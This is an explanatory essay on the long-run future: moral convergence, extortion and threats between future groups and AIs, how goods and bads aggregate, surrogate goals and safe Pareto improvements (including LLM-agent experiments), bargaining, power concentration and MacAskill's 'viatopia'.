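Once Bob has refused, mistreating the animals costs Alice money and gains her nothing, so he has some reason to doubt that she will do it. Unbreakable commitments make trade safer, because each side can trust the other to pay, but they would also remove Bob's doubt by letting Alice bind herself to carry out her threat.

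### Harm done and resources surrendered

Threats can end in harm that nobody wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that want the same resource. Each binds its successor to demand 60% of it and finds out too late that the other has done the same. Similarly, Bob might bind himself never to pay at the same time as Alice binds herself to punish him for refusing.

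The loss from carrying out threats depends on how bad the harm is compared with the good that the same resources could have done. Suppose the correct view is linear, so that twice the resources can do twice as much good, and that groups use 1% of all resources to carry out threats while everyone uses the rest perfectly. If the harm is as bad per galaxy as the best use is good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If the harm is a hundred times as bad, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse think bads could outweigh goods in this way either because the correct view gives them more weight or because intense misery takes fewer resources to produce than enough happiness to offset it. Even if the harm is only as bad per galaxy as the best use is good, the future stops being mostly great if more than a quarter of all resources go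 to carrying out threats.

If Bob always gives in to Alice's threats, no animals suffer, but Alice ends up with his resources. Suppose people with the correct linear view control 10% of the galaxies and surrender nine-tenths of them in response to threats. If everyone else's galaxies are nearly worthless on that view, the value of the future falls from 0.1 to 0.01, even though nobody carries out a threat.

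MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with the correct view may be less willing to threaten others, so they would lose resources to extortion without gaining any from it. They may also be easier targets if they care about distant things. A threat to fill a remote galaxy with suffering would matter to an impartial person but not to someone who cares only about Earth. But if the correct view includes a strict duty never to reward extortion, and others know this, its supporters would be poor targets.

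These conclusions are based on very little research. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they have not looked into threats closely, and that people are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

### Two ways to add up goods and bads

If value has a ceiling, the damage also depends on how goods and bads combine. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* distinguishes two methods. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies a curve that flattens as the total grows. *Separate aggregation* applies the curve to the goods and the bads separately, then combines the results.

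To see the difference, take the curve v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which never rises above 1 or falls below −1. Compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and no bad:

| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | v(9) = 0.90 | v(5) = 0.83 |
| Separate | v(10) + v(−1) = 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 | v(5) = 0.83 |

Joint aggregation favours the first future because it contains more good overall. Separate aggregation favours the second, because the extra five units of good add little and the single unit of bad takes away a lot.

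Now let one unit be a star system's worth of good or bad. Common-sense utopia, which fits around one star, scores v(1) = 0.5, so on this view it barely counts as mostly great. Suppose a civilisation fills all 10²² star systems within reach, and all but one are wonderful. The goods score almost exactly 1, but the one bad system subtracts 0.5, which leaves the future very slightly below the mostly-great threshold. With nine bad systems, the future scores about 0.1.

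This result depends on how easily the goods reach the halfway point. If that took a whole galaxy of flourishing, doing the same damage would take a whole galaxy of misery, which is still only one galaxy in 20 billion. On a separate view that treats goods and bads symmetrically, bads therefore lower the value of the future as easily as goods raise it. If bads count for more than goods, or have no limit, they lower it even more easily.

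People who hold such a view are also easy to extort. Suppose a group owns 10²⁰ wonderful star systems and someone threatens to create one bad one. If the group refuses and the threatener follows through, its score falls to 0.5. If it gives up all but two of its systems, its score is still v(2) = 0.67, so it would rather surrender nearly everything. A group that aggregates jointly would give up no more than one system, because one good system makes up for one bad one.

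Under joint aggregation, a future in which millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out millions of galaxies of misery is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this strange and consider separate aggregation more natural. They also note that if the disvalue of bads has no limit, or a very distant one, joint views may favour extinction, because a small chance of an awful future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

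### The verdicts

MacAskill and Moorhouse use these distinctions to judge whether partial convergence and trade would produce a mostly-great future. The middle column of the table assumes that groups spend a small but meaningful fraction of all resources on carrying out threats. A view is "bounded" here if its ceiling is low enough for humanity to approach.

| Correct moral view | If groups carry out some threats | If society prevents threats |
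|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, bads not especially weighty | Likely: the goods easily outweigh the harm and still come close to the ceiling | Likely: a small share of resources is enough |
| Bounded, joint, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely: the harm cancels much of the good | Likely: little harm is left to cancel the good |
| Bounded, separate | Unlikely: the total is about zero at best, and negative if bads can go further down than goods can go up | Likely: the goods approach their ceiling with little to subtract |
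| Linear, bads not especially weighty | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other groups' ideals fit well with this one | Unlikely for the same reason: groups that always want more gain little from trade |
| Linear, bads weigh heavily | Unlikely: the harm removes value that trade can't replace | Unlikely: trade still adds little |

The optimistic verdict for separate views is stronger than *No Easy Eutopia* supports. If one bad star system in 10²² can keep a future from being mostly great, preventing threats isn't enough. People could also create bad lives through cruelty or carelessness, or because they disagree about which lives are bad. Supporters of such a view could trade with others to avoid this, and most would probably ask for little in return. But the supporters would need a deal with practically everyone, and a way to check that each of them kept it.

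For linear views that don't weigh bads heavily, threats matter less than the shortage of good trades. Moral public goods, which many people value a little and could agree to fund together, may improve the outcome for these views.

### Does value level off as the future grows?

In April 2026, MacAskill proposed a view that doesn't fit neatly into either the linear or the bounded rows. Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (2026) grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It starts from the intuition that a future with a vast range of wonderful lives is better than one that endlessly copies the single best life, whereas the total view implies that the copies are better.

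MacAskill compares kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and the points close to it, but each point has a maximum brightness. The goodness of a world is the total brightness of its wheel. In a toy version with nine cells, the brightness of a cell is x/(x + 1), where x is the wellbeing that reaches it. A world of endless copies of one experience can't score more than 6, because the copies light only one cell and its neighbours, while a world with every kind of experience can approach 9. In the full version, each experience lights only a tiny part of the wheel, and it might take trillions of trillions of different kinds of experience to come close to the maximum.

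On this view, value grows almost in proportion to resources at first. The value of any one kind of experience levels off once there are enormous numbers of near-copies of it, so further resources do much good only if people use them for something new. This could make trade easier. If the utilitarians Ada, who prefers serenity, and Ben, who prefers elation, both held this view, each would eventually want some of the other's favourite experience too.

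The size of the universe complicates this. If it is infinite, other civilisations may already have achieved all possible value, and humanity could add nothing, or only an infinitesimal amount. If it is very large but finite, value may still be roughly linear in practice, as with other ceilings on the value of the whole universe.

The view is also a form of separate aggregation, because MacAskill calculates the brightness of good and bad experiences separately and subtracts one from the other. But a star system full of identical suffering would light only a tiny part of the negative wheel, so it would do much less damage than in the simple model. Someone making a threat could respond by threatening more varied suffering. MacAskill's intuition is that a hell with a different torment for each victim is worse than one that copies the worst torment, though he holds this less firmly than his intuition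 about good lives.

MacAskill sees the treatment of bads as the strongest objection to his view. If bads add up without limit, a minuscule chance of enough suffering can outweigh a near-certain utopia. If their badness levels off, adding suffering to a world that already contains much of the same kind hardly makes it worse, and one barely good life could make up for the addition. Once groups had carried out enough similar threats, further ones would hardly count as a loss. MacAskill softens the problem by supposing that bads level off only at astronomical numbers, but he accepts that it remains in principle.

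### Giving threats a harmless target

Baumann (2018), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, suggested making threats harmless by giving an AI an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, so that threats target this *surrogate goal*. In his example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her, so she comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if he carries out the threat.

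Alice may still pay Bob, and ideally she would be exactly as likely to pay as before. If she became less likely to pay, Bob would have a reason to punish her for adopting the goal by targeting something she really cares about. If she became more likely to pay, she would attract more threats. Surrogate goals therefore address the harm from threats but not the loss of resources to them. Even if surrogate goals were widespread, supporters of the correct view could avoid every atrocity and still lose nearly all their galaxies.

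The surrogate goal also has to be credible, and threats against it have to be about as easy to make as threats against the original goal. This could change if platinum became scarce. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side usually knows exactly how attractive the different threats are. The problem gets harder with many agents. If Alice's relatives also want her to live but each adopts a different surrogate goal, Bob may still prefer to threaten Alice's life because that puts pressure on the whole family.

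In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on language models. They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens an agent's user, for example by saying they will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business. In a matching version, the person threatens only to burn $100. They wanted the agent to give in to both threats equally often.

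Simply explaining the idea to the models worked poorly, but two other methods worked much better. The first trained a model on the responses it had given to ordinary threats. The second used three separate prompts, in which the model detected a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the new version without seeing the original. The second method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

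These experiments used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the agents could only give in or refuse. It is much less clear what a matching threat would be when several groups are involved or the victim can take countermeasures. The harm in a dispute over galaxies could be far harder to match than the harm from an advertising campaign.

### Making conflict cheaper without changing who wins

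Surrogate goals are one example of a *safe Pareto improvement*. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for people who have representatives bargain on their behalf. The people change their representatives' instructions in a way that leaves everyone at least as well off as under the original instructions, however the representatives would have played, so nobody has to predict who would have won or agree on what is fair.

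*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve, and disaster follows if both dare. That disaster resembles a threat that one side refuses and the other carries out.

| Outcome | Original scores | Improved scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
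| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every improved score is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives keep the same structure and they have no reason to play differently. No outcome is worse for either of them. To get these scores, they write down their moves and bind themselves to act on the result. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which the disaster happens only five times in 12, and otherwise both swerve. The other improvements rely on the second player's option to concede completely, which gives the players 8 and 0. Nobody would choose that on its own, but the first player can share the gains.

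Without such a spare option, the players may need an outsider. They could agree to avoid the disaster even if both write "dare", but to pay everything they save to someone who bought the right to that money beforehand. If both dare, each still ends up at −9, so daring is as dangerous as before, but they keep the buyer's original payment. This works only if the buyer has no influence over the dispute. Such an outsider might be hard to find on a cosmic scale, although two separate pairs of rivals could exchange these promises instead.

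Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine moves per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make the players disagree more about which improvement to adopt, so they could end up having to bargain over that choice.

Another version is to simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied programs that renegotiate when their first demands clash in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, their method leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely to the others, provided that the agents can verify how each would have behaved in other circumstances and don't expect to be punished for taking part. Giving in completely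 could still be very bad for an agent.

Agents may also refuse to take part if they expect the other side to demand more once conflict would do less damage, just as insured drivers may take more risks. The Center expects advanced AIs to use safe improvements by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

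### Refusing to pay, and banning threats

Bob could instead bind himself never to give in. This would protect his resources and make threats pointless if everyone learned of it in time. But it would not stop an Alice who had already bound herself, and Baumann warns that people who profit from threats may punish such commitments to discourage them.

A law against threats would deal with both the harm and the lost resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that groups with different values would all accept a reliable system of this kind, or that it would last. A group that expects to profit from extortion would want something in return for agreeing, and its refusal would itself be a kind of threat. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from trades. Banning acts done only because others hate them would require evidence of motive, and banning the acts outright could outlaw things that some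 groups value for their own sake.

A narrower rule is easier to define but protects fewer people. Forethought's proposed "nightwatchman" AIs would stop colonists from creating astronomical amounts of suffering, which would rule out some of the worst threats. But they might ignore a single bad star system, and they would not stop someone from threatening to destroy a wilderness that others consider sacred. MacAskill and Moorhouse still think preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires considerable sacrifices, because most of the views they consider are sensitive to threats.

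### Could the expected value be negative?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that some arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and that further analysis lowered it slightly, to 5–10%. But he sets aside futures with vast suffering, and considers this a big caveat.

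Someone who gives great weight to suffering can use MacAskill and Moorhouse's premises to argue that the true figure is below zero. Suppose the future is worth 0.075 on average if such disasters don't happen. If the worst futures are only as bad as the best are good, a probability of about 7% would cancel that out. If they are 100 times as bad, a probability of less than 0.1% is enough. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the worst feasible future a value of −10,000 to illustrate a view that caps the value of goods but not the disvalue of bads. At that value, a chance of about 1 in 130,000 would make the expected value negative.

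An optimist can answer that threats are less likely to be carried out because people who make them usually want payment, and capable AIs will have strong reasons to avoid destructive conflict. But on the last of these views, carried-out threats would have to be extraordinarily rare. Vast suffering could also come from other sources.

Much therefore depends on how to compare the stakes across moral views. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* considers a gamble with a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The alternative is a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. If every view counts the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important, the gamble is far worse than extinction. If the comparison instead matches views by the goods or bads they agree about, the gamble is much better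 than the alternative. Someone who accepted every probability in MacAskill's estimate would still need to choose between these methods to know whether the expected value is positive.

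## How should power be shared if we do not know which route is open?

Under widespread convergence, almost anyone would reach the correct moral view after reflection and then act on it, so it matters little who holds power. A single ruler with good advice could do as well as a parliament. If only a few people would reach that view, a single ruler is unlikely to be one of them, and those who did would have no power to bargain with. Partial convergence plus trade therefore requires power to be widely shared.

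### One ruler or many?

Suppose the correct view is linear, 1% of people hold it, and everyone else's projects are nearly worthless on that view. A ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of producing a near-best future and a 99% chance of producing almost nothing of value, so the expected value is about 0.01. If everyone instead gets an equal share of the galaxies and nobody trades, the future is worth 0.01 for certain. The two arrangements have the same expected value, and this is also true if 95% of people hold the correct view.

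Trade breaks the tie between shared power and a random ruler in favor of shared power. If other people lose only 1% by accommodating the minority, as in one version of the bargain between lovers of bliss and lovers of wisdom, shared power could produce a future worth up to 0.9. A random ruler is still worth only 0.01, because someone who owns everything has no reason to trade. Sharing power also helps if the correct view is satiable, since 1% of the galaxies may be enough. And it lets people tax themselves to fund goods they all value a little.

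How widely to share power depends on how rare the correct view is. If one person in a hundred holds it, a group of 300 people chosen at random has a 95% chance of including someone who does. If one in a million holds it, the group needs about three million people for the same chance.

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that any single person probably has the wrong moral view, even after reflecting, and that the people who win total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, are likely to be worse than average. He also thinks people reflect better when they have to deal with others as equals, which rulers rarely do. A superintelligent adviser could contradict a ruler, but the ruler could replace it with a more agreeable one.

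The main argument for concentrating power is safety. If many groups can build a dangerous AI or a biological weapon, any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and a small group in control might prevent that. A world with many centres of power might also fail to choose its future. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that competition could determine what happens even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view.

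Whether this argument succeeds depends on which route is open. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if a small group holds power and 70% if power is shared. If nearly everyone would converge, the surviving futures are about equally good, and the small group is the better choice. But if a surviving future would be worth 0.01 under the small group and 0.1 with shared power and trade, the expected value is 0.009 under the small group and 0.07 with shared power.

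MacAskill's compromise is a coalition. If governments are going to build superintelligence, he would rather several democracies built it together than the United States built it alone, because any one democracy might turn authoritarian. If each of five countries had an independent 30% chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would is about 0.2%. But the risks may not be independent, since all five governments could be tempted in the same way by the power AI gives them.

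### When voting blocks a good trade

Sharing power helps a minority only if the rules allow it to use its share. For example, total utilitarians might value some blissful state that most people find distasteful, and the majority could ban it everywhere, including in galaxies that nobody else wants.

A vote can have this result even when a trade would please everyone. Suppose a society of 1,000 people votes on whether to allow the blissful state. Ten people would each give up 1,000 galaxies for permission, 510 would each give up one galaxy to stop them, and the other 480 don't care and don't vote. The ten would lose by 510 to 10, even though they could offer each opponent 19 galaxies and still come out ahead.

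Allowing people to buy votes would fix this case, but it would also let the rich buy permission for cruelty. A constitution could instead let each group use its own resources as it likes, except for a short list of prohibited acts. But the majority might write that list, and could use it to ban the blissful state.

People may also vote to show which side they are on. One vote rarely decides a large election, so someone who supports a disastrous policy out of loyalty gives up almost nothing by doing so. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a democratic decision about the long-run future could reflect such loyalties more than voters' judgement.

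They also distinguish rules that give people what they want from rules that combine people's best guesses about what is right. Majority voting can do the second very well. In 1785 the mathematician Condorcet showed that if people vote independently between two options, and each is more likely than not to choose the better one, the majority of a large group will nearly always choose it. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter is right only 40% of the time. Majority voting therefore suits a society in which most people tend towards the moral truth. If only a minority does, it is safer to give each group a share of the resources than to let the majority decide how to use all of them.

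### What a Nash bargain depends on

Groups could bargain instead of voting. Tomasik used Nash's rule to find a compromise between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, and the same rule could apply to the long-run future. Let d₁ and d₂ be what two groups would get if the talks failed, which is known as their fallback. The rule selects the available outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

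where u₁ and u₂ are the values the groups place on that outcome. Multiplying all of one group's values by ten does not change the result, so nobody has to compare one group's satisfaction with another's.

How much each group gets from a deal depends heavily on what it would get without one. Suppose two groups with linear values are dividing 100 galaxies. If both would get nothing without a deal, they take 50 each. If failing to agree would instead leave one group with 60 galaxies and the other with 10, and destroy the remaining 30, they split those 30 equally and end up with 75 and 25. A group can therefore gain a lot by arming itself before the talks begin, and a group that can't defend itself will do badly however good its values are.

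The outcome of a bargain also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose 99 people want the galaxies for one purpose, one person wants them for another, and no one gets anything without a deal. The dissenter gets half the galaxies if they bargain as two blocs, but one in 100 if they bargain as 100 individuals.

Nash's rule also shows why MacAskill and Moorhouse think it matters whether people bargain before or after they become rich. Suppose most people are poor and value becoming comfortable as much as 100 galaxies, although making them comfortable would take almost no resources. A utilitarian minority wants only galaxies, and there are 100 to divide.

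- **Before people are rich.** The majority will stay poor unless the talks succeed. If it gets y galaxies, it gains 100 + y and the minority gains 100 − y. The product is 10,000 − y², which is greatest when y is 0. The majority becomes comfortable and the minority takes every galaxy.
- **After people are rich.** The majority is already comfortable, so it gains only y. The product is y(100 − y), which is greatest when y is 50, and each side takes half.

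The date of bargaining matters here only because it changes the fallback, meaning what each side gets without a deal. If the majority expects AI to make everyone comfortable with or without a deal, the minority gains nothing by bargaining early. A minority that kept people poor until they signed would be close to extorting them. Early bargaining also leaves less time for reflection, so people might sell their galaxies before finding out what they want, and there might not yet be a minority with the right values to buy them.

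### Should people seek power for their own values?

If the target is narrow and other people won't aim for it, a person might conclude that they should seek as much power as possible for themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this conclusion. They consider three scenarios for what would happen under good conditions:

1. **Almost no convergence.** Beings with different preferences hardly ever reach the same moral view.
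2. **Convergence among humans only.** Humans generally agree with each other, but aliens and AIs do not agree with them.
3. **Broad convergence.** A fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs reach the same view.

Many people believe that humans would converge on the same moral views but AIs would not. If they are right, it matters little which humans hold power, but it matters a great deal whether AIs do. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this scenario less plausible than the others, because shared human preferences seem too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Anything that does lead people there, such as very strong arguments or the nature of good experiences, would probably lead other beings there too.

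Their case against power-seeking compares the first scenario with the third. For someone with a billionth of all power in a world with almost no convergence, the future is on track to be worth, by their own standards, a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if they controlled everything. If they spent their life successfully seeking power, they might multiply their power by 100, which would raise the value of the future in proportion, to one millionth. The gain is therefore also about one millionth.

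Under broad convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that a surviving future achieves 10% of its potential. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Adding one in 100,000 to the chance of survival raises the expected value by 0.00001 × 0.1, or one in a million. Adding slightly more than one in a million to the share of potential that a surviving future achieves raises it by the same amount. They think that a person who devoted their life to either task could achieve more than this.

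The survival figure is plausible but far from certain. If 10,000 people together reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, their average contribution would be one in 100,000.

The comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who gives the first scenario a 90% chance and the third a 5% chance would need to achieve 18 times as much in the third for the two to matter equally. Tyler John put the chance of general convergence at about 2.4 in a million. At those odds, one person's work would have to raise the value of the future by about 0.4, which is absurd.

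A hundredfold increase in power overestimates what most people could gain but greatly underestimates what a few could. Someone who could take control of a government or a leading AI company might go from a billionth of all power to a hundredth. In the first scenario, the future would be worth about 0.1 by that person's standards, a gain 100,000 times as large as in the example. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their argument may not hold for people who can multiply their power enormously, but these are the people whose power-seeking is most dangerous.

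A struggle for control could also cause a catastrophe. If it made extinction one percentage point more likely, the loss under broad convergence would be 0.001. That is a thousand times the ordinary power-seeker's gain but only a hundredth of the would-be ruler's. This comparison may therefore not persuade would-be rulers to stop, but everyone else has a simpler reason to stop them. If people's values don't converge and a ruler wins, everyone else loses almost everything they hoped for.

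MacAskill gives a second reason to focus on broad convergence, which the essay describes as much more debatable. He expects to care about what happens on a cosmic scale mainly if values converge. If they don't, his values after reflection would probably be closer to today's common sense, so less would be at stake for him. Others may not feel this way.

The three scenarios also leave out the case that matters most for trade, in which perhaps one person in a thousand would reach the correct view. Someone in that minority has allies who share that view, and keeping power dispersed and trade legal would help all of them.

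### Aiming for a waystation

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society should first get into a good position to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He calls a society in that position a "viatopia". Similarly, people lost in the wilderness can see the point of climbing to higher ground even if they don't know where they should end up.

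MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but most past utopias look terrible to later generations. Protopians, a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks the protopian approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, faster AI development could lead to cures for diseases sooner, but slower development would give people more time to become wiser and better at cooperating.

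The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have primary goods too, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible and help people reflect on their values.

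In a note to the Effective Altruism Forum version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), MacAskill defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This is a loose standard, because a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would meet it. For moral views on which value can't be measured this way, he suggests a stricter test that requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one.

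Different arrangements suit the two routes. In a "long reflection", a safe and stable society works out what is best before acting. This is most promising if people's moral views would converge. In Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", communities pursue different ideals, people can leave whenever they like, and nobody can impose their ideal on anyone else. This suits a world of lasting disagreement better, although it would still need rules for dividing resources and protecting beings who can't leave.

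In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill gave a ban on settling other star systems before 2100 as an example of a decision that keeps options open. If about 3.6 galaxies a year pass out of reach, waiting until then would put fewer than 300 of the 20 billion out of reach. But somebody would have to stop every launch, and an authority strong enough to do that might be strong enough to take over. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out the general difficulty of making open-ended institutions hard to overturn while keeping everything else easy to change.

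David Mathers, a reader on the Forum, doubted that people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's examples suggest they might be, because people can judge that peace and knowledge are useful for many purposes without knowing which purpose is best, just as a teenager can see the value of education before choosing a career. This reasoning works less well for contested choices, such as how much power AIs should have. Mathers also noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power. MacAskill has since put the distribution of power first among the questions he thinks a viatopia must answer.

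MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but another Forum reader, Wei Dai, objects that people disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and he suspects that solving this would require a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that everyone would find convincing. Partial convergence requires less, since only some people have to reflect well. But those people would still need power, and an AI that made bad arguments more persuasive could leave very few people who reflect well.

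A reader called Simon suggested relying on markets, with taxes on harmful side effects and laws to stop any one superintelligence from dominating. Toby Ord replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. This could be true even if one person had a wonderful life and eight billion were miserable. A market can reach a much better result if society first redistributes wealth, and Simon agreed that redistribution was important. The initial division of wealth also matters for the trade route, because a minority that starts without resources cannot trade for what it wants.

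### Improving the region we are in

The reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* who preferred reliable progress to a narrow target compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. This reader's priority is to rebuild the ship, by reforming institutions and perhaps even human psychology, so that it keeps moving towards better regions.

The reader drew a parallel with *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), in which the political philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that people often have to choose between improving their society now and moving it closer to an ideal. Gaus (2018) illustrates this with a society that can use votes, officials or markets to make decisions in each of four areas. There are 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, and he gives four of them illustrative scores for justice, as one kind of socialist might:

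| Society | Public goods | Private goods | Incomes | Jobs | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Officials | Market | Market | Market | 50 |
| One step towards the ideal | Votes | Market | Market | Market | 40 |
| One step away from it | Officials | Market | Officials | Market | 60 |
| The ideal | Votes | Market | Votes | Votes | 100 |

Putting public goods to a vote makes the society more like the ideal but less just, because the rich may control the vote while incomes remain very unequal. Letting officials set incomes has the opposite effects. The ideal's score of 100 is the least reliable, since nobody has lived in such a society. Gaus expects that people who got closer to the ideal would almost certainly change their minds about it.

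Conflicts like this arise because the institutions affect each other. A narrow target alone does not produce them. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model, where value is the product of independent factors, the target is very narrow, but raising any factor always improves the total, so a society that kept making improvements would eventually reach it. Gaus's problem appears only when improving one thing makes another worse or changes what would be best elsewhere.

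Räikkä (2017) replies in *Gaus on Ideal Justice* that people can often pursue both goals at once. A school principal can ask one committee to find a way to end bullying and another to deal fairly with the cases that occur in the meantime. If she can't afford both, the aims conflict, but only because money is short. Similarly, a society can reduce poverty now and still fund research into what a much better future would require.

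Some choices can't be combined, however. A society can't both settle a galaxy now and leave that decision to later generations. Suppose that settling now would certainly add 0.01 to the value of the future but would remove a 10% chance of adding 0.5. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.05, five times as much, but someone who always takes the next certain improvement would settle immediately. Gaus could fairly ask how anyone knows that the chance is 10%, but waiting is better whenever the chance is above 2%, so people can sometimes make the choice without knowing much about the ideal.

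### Living with disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind but speak for themselves, argue that society does not need to find the correct moral view. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics under ideal conditions. They borrow the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt. Each patch is a community with its own values, and the stitches are laws, customs and institutions.

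Leibo and colleagues argue that people live together peacefully because they have ways to handle disagreement. For example, someone who thinks a court ruling is wrong may still obey it because they accept the court's authority. Leibo and colleagues want AI development to work similarly. Communities would shape the AI systems they use, and users, developers, platforms and regulators would each have some authority over those systems. They see the greatest danger in one person, group or AI becoming powerful enough to destabilise everyone else.

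In a world with almost no moral convergence, everyone is tempted to seek power, but nearly everyone would lose if they all gave in to that temptation. They therefore have good reason to support institutions that stop any group from dominating. Supporters of moral trade would want many of the same institutions.

Leibo and colleagues also argue that deep disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. Such persistence is weak evidence about whether people would agree after ideal reflection, just as present agreement is. But their practical advice only requires disagreement to last until people have made the most important decisions, which is much easier to believe.

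A greater difficulty is that peace between communities can be terrible for those who have no say. Before the American Civil War, free and slave states kept the Union together for decades through compromises that left millions enslaved. Leibo and colleagues defend widely shared rules against extreme acts, such as war crimes, as a way to protect coexistence. But mistreating digital minds that never complain might not threaten coexistence. A patchwork of communities would protect those minds only if some group with bargaining power cared about them, or if their owners came to see that mistreating them was wrong.
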